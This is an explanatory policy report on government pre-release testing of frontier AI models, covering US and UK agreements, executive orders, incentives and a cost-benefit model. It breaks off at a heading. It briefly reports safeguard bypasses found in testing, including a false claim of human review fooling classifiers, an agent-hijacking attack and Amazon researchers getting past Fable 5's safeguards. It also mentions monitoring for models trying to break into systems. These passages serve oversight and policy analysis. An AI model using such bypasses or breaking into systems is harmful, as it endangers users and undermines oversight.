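# Incentives in government agreements with AI developers to test models before release

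## What is a government agreement to test AI models before release?

In a testing agreement, a company that develops AI models agrees to let a government body examine a new model, usually before the public can use it. These agreements cover frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Only a few companies build them, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements with the US government. The testers look mostly for capabilities that affect public safety and national security, such as whether a model can break into a computer network on its own or help someone with little training make a chemical weapon. Developers enter these agreements voluntarily in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

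Two institutes do most of the testing. The American one is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. CAISI has had three names, and its official page now uses the newest, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government.

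Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. It covers similar dangers and some others, such as a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to carry out long sequences of actions without supervision.

Neither institute needs an agreement to test a model that has already been released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the two institutes then examined its hacking abilities together, as they reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But a warning after release comes late, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. An agreement gives the institutes access to the model while the developer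 can still change it or hold it back.

### From the end of training to the launch

When a developer finishes training a new model, it usually has a version that will try to answer almost any request, which specialists call "helpful-only". The developer then adds safeguards: training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block certain answers, and monitoring of how customers use it. Its own staff test the result, and its managers choose a launch date. The outside test has to take place after the model is nearly finished and before that date.

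The time between receiving a model and its release can be short, so testers do much of their work before the model arrives. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from the AI Security Institute's first year, describes how staff design their tests, have them reviewed and outline the report in advance. It compares this to preregistration, in which scientists fix their methods before seeing any data.

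Testers want more access than an ordinary customer has. The institute asks for the helpful-only version as well as the one planned for release, and asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. This access matters because, if the public version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is only refusing to share it. The first person to find out may then be a criminal who gets around the refusal. The testers also want to talk with the engineers who know the model best and to see the developer's own test results. CAISI works in a similar way. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, but NIST does not say how often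 they don't.

The cheapest tests are automated. The model answers large sets of questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by human experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden piece of text (the "flag") inside a target computer. Experts also probe the model by hand, a practice known as red teaming. The slowest and most expensive method is an uplift study, in which testers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search.

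UK AISI planned to begin with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. A worrying jump in capability would trigger one to two weeks of more intensive work, with new attacks on the safeguards and some expert probing. If those results were also alarming, full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study would follow over several weeks. Testing a model through every stage could therefore take a month or more. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. To save time, it was considering running most tests on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one, but it said that how similar the two must be was still an open scientific question.

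Each side has information to protect from the other. The developer is handing over an unreleased product, so UK AISI gives code names to the companies and to each test, and restricts access to a named list of staff. The testers want guarantees that the developer will not log their test sessions, because a developer with a record of the questions could, deliberately or by accident, train a later model to do well on them, and the test would lose its value.

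After testing, the testers report to the developer, ideally before the launch. They can describe what the model could do, how it compared with earlier models or human experts, and which attacks got past the safeguards. The developer may then strengthen a filter, retrain the model, postpone the launch or change nothing. UK AISI said explicitly that it does not certify systems as safe, because the science is too new for anyone to do so confidently.

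The government also learns about a model's capabilities before the public sees them, so it can prepare. The public may have to wait until after the release for the test results. For example, the AI Security Institute's post on the joint British and American pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model is dated December 18, 2024, almost two weeks after OpenAI launched the full version.

### Three legal forms

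In a testing agreement, the government usually buys nothing. The developer provides access to the model, the government provides its testers' time and expertise, and neither pays the other. News reports tend to call these agreements deals, a loose term that can make them sound like contracts. Three legal forms are in use around AI testing, and they differ considerably in what happens when one side fails to do what it agreed to.

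The most common form of agreement for pre-release access is the memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do. Courts usually don't enforce MoUs, although this depends on the document's wording rather than its title. The first American testing agreements were MoUs, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic continue under "updated MOUs". NIST has announced newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and stated their purpose, but not their legal form. According to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government has broader MoUs with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

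A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is more formal, and is the standard American agreement for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Federal law allows the laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money, and it expressly distinguishes a CRADA from a procurement contract. CAISI has signed CRADAs with organizations that help it build tests, including OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that its owner wants to keep private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as research on ways to evaluate a model even when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. If the research succeeds, developers and the government would have less reason to be guarded with each other during a pre-release test.

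Another partner is the data company Scale AI. It worked with CAISI to produce a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it was important to keep the questions away from the models, which otherwise learn to fit widely circulated tests.

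A procurement contract is the only one of these agreements in which the government pays a firm for goods or services. Both sides can go to court over a breach. Procurement can also involve testing. According to NIST, CAISI has an MoU to support evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. If a product tests badly, the buyer can refuse it, whereas a tester working under an MoU with a developer has no purchase to cancel or payment to withhold.

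### How the agreements came about

The practice is only a few years old. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. The agreement was a political pledge not backed by statute. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute at about the same time.

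The first American agreements followed on August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which set up a framework for the institute to access each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

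Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI on June 3, 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* highlighted the removal of the word "safety". According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the institute's main role appeared to be more or less the same, and its voluntary agreements and risk evaluations continued. The third name, CAISSI, was in use by October 2026. It probably comes from a presidential directive that agencies should say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

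On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring government clearance for new models. Axios described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

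President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the agencies no authority to create a mandatory license. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

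A separate accord between the White House and six companies covers the companies' internal controls and outside auditors. The companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such an auditor works for the company that hires it, whereas CAISI and UK AISI answer to their governments.

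### Shared aims and separate interests

Both sides describe the agreements as a common effort. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that combining government expertise with the company's experience of running AI systems puts the partners in a better position to manage risks to national security and public safety. Neither a developer nor a government wants a model to help with a terrorist attack, but they can disagree about how much delay or expense is worth accepting to prevent one.

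An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a decision. If a developer releases a model and a criminal gang uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear much of the loss, although they had no say in the release.

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting one party (the agent) to act for another (the principal) when the agent has its own interests and knows more. A government that wants to know how dangerous a model is depends on the developer. The developer's engineers have worked with the model for months, and its managers decide which version the testers see and for how long.

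Incentive alignment means that the most profitable action for the developer also serves the public aim. If testers find a flaw in a filter a month before launch and the repair takes two days, both the developer and the public benefit from the repair. If they find it the day before launch and the repair takes six weeks, the developer would have to give up six weeks of revenue, and perhaps let a competitor release first, to prevent harm that would fall mostly on people outside the company.

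The developer's goals may be exactly the same in both cases, but acting on them means giving up more in one case than in the other, and under a voluntary agreement the developer decides whether to do so. If shared goals are enough even when the developer controls both access to the model and its launch date, an MoU and a good working relationship may be all that pre-release testing needs. Otherwise, more meetings and warmer statements of purpose will not help much, and a term in the agreement or a law has to change what the developer stands to gain or lose.

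## What do the published agreements oblige each side to do?

The published agreements legally oblige each side to do very little. The British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind is public but not binding. NIST has described CAISI's agreements with American developers without publishing their text, and the White House has refused to release its review framework even after a lawsuit. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 carries no penalty for breaking it.

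The wording of the agreements still matters, because shared goals can only hold a partnership together if each side knows what it has agreed to do. When a promise is vague, a developer can sincerely believe it has kept it while the testers believe it has not.

### Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind

The fullest public text is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published on December 11, 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for UK AISI. Liz Kendall, the minister in charge, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed it.

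Most of the memorandum covers subjects other than AI security. Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for ministries. British scientists will get priority access to the company's research tools. AI security comes third, in two short paragraphs. In the second paragraph, Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", to do joint research, and to exchange technical information about what the models can do, whether AI progress is speeding up, and what economic effects and security risks are emerging.

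The memorandum doesn't define "priority technical access", and neither paragraph mentions a model's release. UK AISI would clearly have priority access if it received a model three weeks before launch, but Google DeepMind could argue that receiving it on launch day with higher usage limits than other customers also counts. The text doesn't specify whether the testers receive the helpful-only version or can switch off the safeguards, who chooses the tests, or whether the institute may publish its results. Google DeepMind has no duty to respond to the testers' findings.

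DSIT promises even less. It doesn't commit to finishing testing by a certain date, keeping an unreleased model secure, or reporting its findings before the launch, all of which would matter to a developer. The text does require the parties to handle shared data in line with privacy law and to sign a separate agreement before processing any personal data.

The memorandum can leave so much open because of its general terms. It is voluntary and "not legally binding", runs for 36 months from the last signature (roughly to the end of 2028), and creates no financial commitments. It has no clause on leaving early, but either side can simply stop. It also allows for other agreements, existing or future, that do bind the parties, so another document could contain more precise terms on testing.

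One clause deals directly with incentives by providing that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind or its affiliates when they compete for government business. The obvious reason is that the same document discusses supplying Gemini to government departments, and competitors might otherwise suspect Google of trading access to its models for contracts. But the clause also rules out a reward or penalty that could have strengthened the promise of access. If Google DeepMind handed over its next model too late for useful testing, the government could not hold that against the company when awarding a later contract.

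### What a binding research agreement settles

Two parties can put much more in writing in a CRADA, the American form of agreement for joint research. In 2023, NIST drew up a standard CRADA for what it now calls the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Organizations can join if they have expertise, products, data or models to contribute, and NIST says every participant it selects must sign the CRADA. CAISI's testing agreements are separate documents, and nothing public indicates that they contain the same terms.

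Federal law sets some terms of every CRADA. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a company supplies for the research. For up to five years, it may also protect results of the joint work that would have counted as confidential if the company had produced them, including by refusing to release them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records. A company can get a license to inventions that government employees make under the agreement, including an exclusive license in an agreed field, but the government keeps the right to use them without paying.

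The parties settle the remaining points in the agreement. A CRADA ordinarily covers who may publish results and what review must come first, who is liable if something goes wrong, and how a party can withdraw.

A government tester might discover a new way around a developer's filters that also works on two competitors' models. The developer may want to keep the method secret until it has a fix, the tester may want to warn the competitors, and researchers may want to read about it. A clause on confidentiality and publication would settle this before testing began. The British memorandum has no such clause, so the two sides would have to negotiate after the discovery, possibly days before a launch.

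A binding agreement can still leave the decision to release a model entirely to the developer. NIST's published *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* contains the terms under which outsiders submit AI models for evaluation in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. Under those terms, the program is exploratory research, and NIST will not use it to test models for oversight, reporting or certification. A company could submit its model, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaching that provision. The document also shows that NIST can publish the terms of an evaluation agreement without revealing anything about a particular company's model.

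### CAISI's agreements with American developers

The main public source on the newest American agreements is the announcement of May 5, 2026, which covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and to do other research. They also support testing in classified environments. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

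The announcement also describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". This is the closest it comes to explaining what happens after a bad result. If CAISI found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the developer would decide whether to fix the problem, and nothing in the announcement suggests the developer would have to delay the launch.

NIST doesn't say how many days before release a developer must hand over a model, or whether it must supply a version with reduced safeguards. It is also not public who chooses the tests, whether CAISI needs a developer's consent to publish results, what happens if one side breaks the agreement, how a party can leave, or whether all the developers accepted the same terms.

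NIST says that the parties renegotiated the first agreements, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it does not say which clauses they changed. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original versions did not provide for public transparency about testing.

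Even the phrase "before release" needs a definition. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as saying, when the 2024 agreements came out, that the institute would test models "before widespread deployment". A developer can give a model to dozens of corporate customers months before deploying it widely. A test in that period would come before the public launch but after those customers had access to the model.

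NIST says the new agreements are flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. Economists call a contract "incomplete" if it does not say what happens in every situation that may arise. Some incompleteness is sensible here, because nobody in 2024 could have listed every capability that testers would want to check in 2026. Flexibility is a much weaker reason for leaving open a delivery date or the right to publish, because those terms don't depend on what the next model can do. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's agreements leave those terms open.

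### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order is public and more specific about timing than the British memorandum or CAISI's announcement, but it instructs federal agencies, and no developer signed it. Its third section mainly requires the agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to the most capable ones.

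Those models are the "covered frontier models". The order has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, determine what counts as one. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director rules on each model or only sets the threshold, but the order gives the decision to nobody else. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in the scheme as a whole but is not among those the director must consult on this decision.

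The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't tell from public documents whether its model qualifies and has to ask the government. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

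#### When the 30 days begin and end

Under the text in the Federal Register, developers would provide access for "up to 30 days" before they plan to give the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a covered model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar tool. News coverage often simplifies this to a 30-day review before release.

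Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1. The 30 days count back from October 1, a date the developer chose, so government access would begin on September 1 at the earliest. But "up to" sets a maximum and no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model on September 28, three days before the banks received it, would also satisfy the wording. The government might keep testing through October, but the order doesn't provide for that. If a developer has no trusted-partner stage, the text contains no date to count from.

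The administration had earlier considered a longer review, of 90 days, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. UK AISI's full sequence of tests could take a month or more, so even the maximum period under the order might be too short to complete them.

#### What each side would get

The government would get early access and help choose the trusted partners. The choice of partners has commercial consequences, because an early customer of a powerful model may gain an advantage over its competitors, and the developer may want to sell to a customer the government would not choose.

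In return, the order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. The order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so if an official leaked an unreleased model, the developer would need another law or agreement to sue under.

#### Does the order ban compulsory review?

The order also states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory system of licenses, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as authority for such a system, but the sentence doesn't ban one or take away powers that officials have under other laws.

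The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later, on June 12, when it relied on export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Worldwide access ended within ninety minutes, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a sworn statement by a lawyer at the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The department later let selected organizations use one of the models, and it withdrew the controls on June 30.

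After that episode, a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary its participation was. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, calling the framework "voluntary" in name only. The order's text doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a developer that stays out breaks none of the order's rules. But developers also have to consider what else the government could do to them, and the Anthropic case is a recent example.

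The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. The two concerns are compatible, because the government could have great informal influence over the companies it deals with closely and still learn nothing about a model from a developer that doesn't join.

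### The framework that the White House won't publish

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework. A White House official said it was complete by the August 1 deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies at the White House. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the government had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies.

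This leaves out developers that were not consulted. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about it. A company that hasn't seen the framework can't estimate how long a review would delay its launch or what it would have to disclose, so it can't sensibly decide whether to join. The three developers that commented on the draft could also have tried to shape the terms in their own favor, although there is no public evidence that they did.

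Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under FOIA on August 7, and on September 1 it sued four federal bodies, including the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The group wants to know what the framework contains, who takes part and what legal authority it rests on. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the framework covers models whose code the developers don't release to the public. If that's right, it doesn't cover models with published weights.

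Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In an October 30 letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director said it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them.

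#### What the list of withheld records reveals

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the letter's accompanying index, which describes each record. The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026, is seven pages long. The record that the government offers on legal authority is a seven-page draft executive order from May.

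The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. It appears that developers propose customers and the government clears them. The earliest message dates from June 25, about five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners while they were still writing the rules.

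Bot Mutiny is a secondary source, and an index with one-line descriptions can't show how often the government refused a name or whether any developer objected. Still, the messages are better evidence than the order alone that the government has had real influence over who gets these models first.

#### The case for secrecy

The government gives several legal grounds for withholding the framework, including a national security exemption that applies to classified information. But when the White House announced in August that the framework was complete, it acknowledged that the document was not classified, according to El-Mallawany. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. The national security claim is hard to reconcile with these remarks unless officials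 classified the framework later or the remarks concerned only part of it.

Secrecy is easy to defend for benchmark questions, which a developer could use to train a model to score just below the threshold, and for customer lists, which are commercially sensitive. But publishing a clause on how many days the government gets, or on how a company can withdraw, would reveal nothing about the questions. El-Mallawany cites an essay in which Jake Taylor, whom she identifies as CAISI's founding director, argues for public, standardized testing tools and says that trusted, independent standards are worth more than any risk from disclosure.

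Neither a release of the text nor a court ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### The White House Accord of September 29, 2026

The newest document, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", deals instead with how companies should check themselves. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

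National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies commit to. Each company should monitor its models during training and after deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the models themselves to break into computer systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer.

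None of this gives CAISI access to a model. The accord assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies, sets no penalties, and doesn't specify who the auditors are or exactly what they must test. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which is broadly favorable, criticizes the accord for not explaining when or on what grounds the government may intervene. It also notes that each company can choose its own auditor.

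The accord may require little that is new. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece hostile to the large developers, argues that they already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight before they signed. It says the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines. The companies' year-end date for hiring an external auditor must therefore come from elsewhere. National Law Review is more favorable to the audit commitment, because someone other than a company's managers will also judge whether its controls work.

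If a company breaks its word, one possible remedy is action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, which can pursue companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute reports the argument that a company could face such action if it publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one. The argument is plausible but untested against this accord, and loose wording would make a breach hard to prove. For example, if a company gave its auditor two days and a summary document, the FTC would have to show that this was not what the company had promised.

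This remedy also depends on the promise being public. An undisclosed clause in one of CAISI's agreements can't easily mislead customers, so secrecy weakens one of the few ways to hold a developer to its commitments.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, though not for breaking the accord. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. The force was created on October 4 and is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due by around the beginning of February 2027.

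### The terms side by side

In the table, "stated" means a public text or official announcement contains a term on the point, however vague. "Absent" means the public text has no such term, and "not public" means the parties have not disclosed whether one exists or what it contains.

| Instrument | Access for government testers | Timing | Choice of tests | Publication of results | Remedy for breach | Exit |
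|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Google DeepMind memorandum, December 2025 | Stated: "priority technical access" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent; not legally binding | Absent; expires after 36 months |
| CAISI agreements, as announced in May 2026 | Stated: before and after release | Not public beyond "before" and "after" | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Stated: covered frontier models, if the developer takes part | Stated: up to 30 days before planned release to trusted partners | Stated for designation (a classified cyber benchmark); absent for the access period | Absent; agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Absent; creates no enforceable rights | Absent; participation is voluntary |
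| Voluntary framework, dated July 31, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Absent; provides for a company's own outside auditor | Absent | Absent | Absent; a board committee oversees the audit reports | Absent; FTC action possible but untested | Absent |

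## Where do a developer's interests match the public's, and where do they part?

A developer and the public both gain when a government test finds a flaw that the developer can fix without delaying the launch. Their interests diverge when the test slows the developer down, when testers don't look where the flaw is, or when most of the harm would fall on other people. The developer largely controls access and timing, so how useful a test is depends heavily on what the developer stands to gain or lose from it.

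### What a developer gains

Developers say they take part mainly for expertise they lack. Microsoft tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise", as Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). Google declined to comment further, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the government is particularly strong in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack, and how).

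A private company can't easily judge which details about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because some of the knowledge it would need is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier, a smaller AI system that scans conversations for signs of nuclear misuse. Anthropic now runs it on customer traffic.

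Testers also find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Government testers discovered that Anthropic's early classifiers would let a harmful request through if the text falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it, and the company fixed the flaw. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that could have let CAISI take over the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws that made it possible within one business day.

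A test can also help sales. OpenAI lists trust and wider adoption of AI among the benefits of its work with the two institutes. Lisa Falzone, president of the security company Athena Security, expects that a federal review "could become a meaningful trust signal in procurement", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Others interviewed for the article thought buyers might come to expect participation even though no law requires it.

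The developer may also hope for goodwill from officials, but the Fable 5 episode shows how little it can count on this goodwill. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years before the export controls of June 2026. The work may have helped the company recover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In the same post, the company offered the government earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

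Companies wrote most of these accounts to present their cooperation in a good light. The technical benefits they describe are specific enough to be credible. But a company that took part mainly to avoid regulation probably wouldn't say so in a blog post.

### What a developer risks

The most obvious drawback for developers is delay. They plan launches months ahead and coordinate them with other products, customers' projects and competitors' moves, according to TechTarget, so even a voluntary review can disrupt a schedule. The federal review period was reportedly cut from 90 days to 30, which suggests that its length was a concern.

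Leaks are another danger, and deeper tests require developers to share more material that could leak. Anthropic gave government testers unprotected versions of its models, descriptions of its safeguards and lists of known weaknesses. This material would also be very useful to a competitor or a criminal.

Even a minor flaw can bring a developer bad publicity. The government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and it acted against the model three days after launch. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the one attack demonstration. If the company is right, its best models went offline over a flaw that gave attackers nothing new. Although Amazon's researchers found the problem, rather than government testers, other developers may conclude that it is risky to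 let officials hear about a weakness.

A test report could become evidence against the developer. If a tester warns a developer about a flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer or a regulator could use the warning to argue that the company knew of the danger. No lawsuit appears to have depended on a government test of an AI model, so the size of this risk is unknown. It could still lead a cautious legal department to prefer a spoken briefing to a written one, or a narrow test to a broad one.

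### Would a developer accept a 30-day delay?

These gains and losses can add up differently for the developer and for society, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A developer has a model ready to launch. A government test would delay the launch by 30 days and cost the developer $10 million a day in lost business. The delay would also cost society as a whole $10 million a day, because people would have to wait for a useful product. The model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that the developer has missed, and the test would have a 50% chance of finding such a flaw. If nobody finds the flaw before launch, it will cost the developer $4 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $40 billion. The reputational benefit of having a tested model is worth $50 million to the developer.

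The developer gains from waiting if:

**p × q × L + R > c × d**

Here p is the chance of a serious flaw, q is the chance that the test finds it, L is the developer's loss from the flaw, R is the value of the better reputation, c is the cost of a day's delay and d is the number of days.

The chance that a flaw exists and the test finds it is 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. For the developer, avoiding a 2.5% chance of losing $4 billion is worth $100 million on average. The gain in reputation adds $50 million, but waiting costs $300 million, so the developer declines. For society, avoiding a 2.5% chance of losing $40 billion is worth $1 billion, and waiting costs the same $300 million. Society's total leaves out reputation, on the assumption that any business the developer gains from it comes from competitors. By declining, the developer saves $150 million and society forgoes a net benefit of $700 million.

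The developer would accept a delay of up to 15 days, since $150 million divided by $10 million is 15. Society would benefit from a test even if it took 100 days. The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Value in the example | Developer gains from the test if the value is | Society gains if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | 30 days | under 15 days | under 100 days |
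| Cost of each day | $10 million | under $5 million | under about $33 million |
| Chance of a serious flaw | 5% | over 12.5% | over 1.5% |
| Chance that the test finds it | 50% | no value is high enough | over 15% |
| Loss from the flaw | $4 billion for the developer, $40 billion for everyone | over $10 billion | over $12 billion |
| Value of reputation | $50 million | over $200 million | not counted |

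Better tests alone would not persuade the developer to test before release, because even a perfect test would be worth only $250 million to it, less than the cost of waiting. Making the developer bear $10 billion of the $40 billion loss, for example through penalties, would be enough. Halving the delay would let the developer break even on testing without changing who pays for the harm.

The example assumes that the developer can repair the flaw at no extra cost, but a difficult repair would make finding the flaw less attractive. It also assumes that society loses as much from a day's delay as the developer does. Society loses less if customers buy a competitor's product in the meantime, and more if the model would have helped doctors or programmers do work worth far more than the model's price.

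#### The numbers nobody has measured

No public estimate appears to exist for most of these inputs. The chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw is hard to measure because such flaws are rare and each new model is different. To learn how often tests find them, researchers could plant known flaws and count how many the testers catch, or count the serious flaws that surface after a clean result. Any estimate of the total loss from a disaster that hasn't happened is a guess, and the developer's share of that loss depends on what courts and customers would do. The evidence for the value of a tested model's reputation is, for now, opinion such as Falzone's.

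The developer can probably estimate the cost of delay, but it has a reason to quote a high figure when it argues for a shorter review. Fable 5's suspension was close to an experiment on that cost, since Anthropic earned nothing from a leading model for almost three weeks. Anthropic didn't say in its post on the episode how much revenue it lost.

#### Why real developers take part anyway

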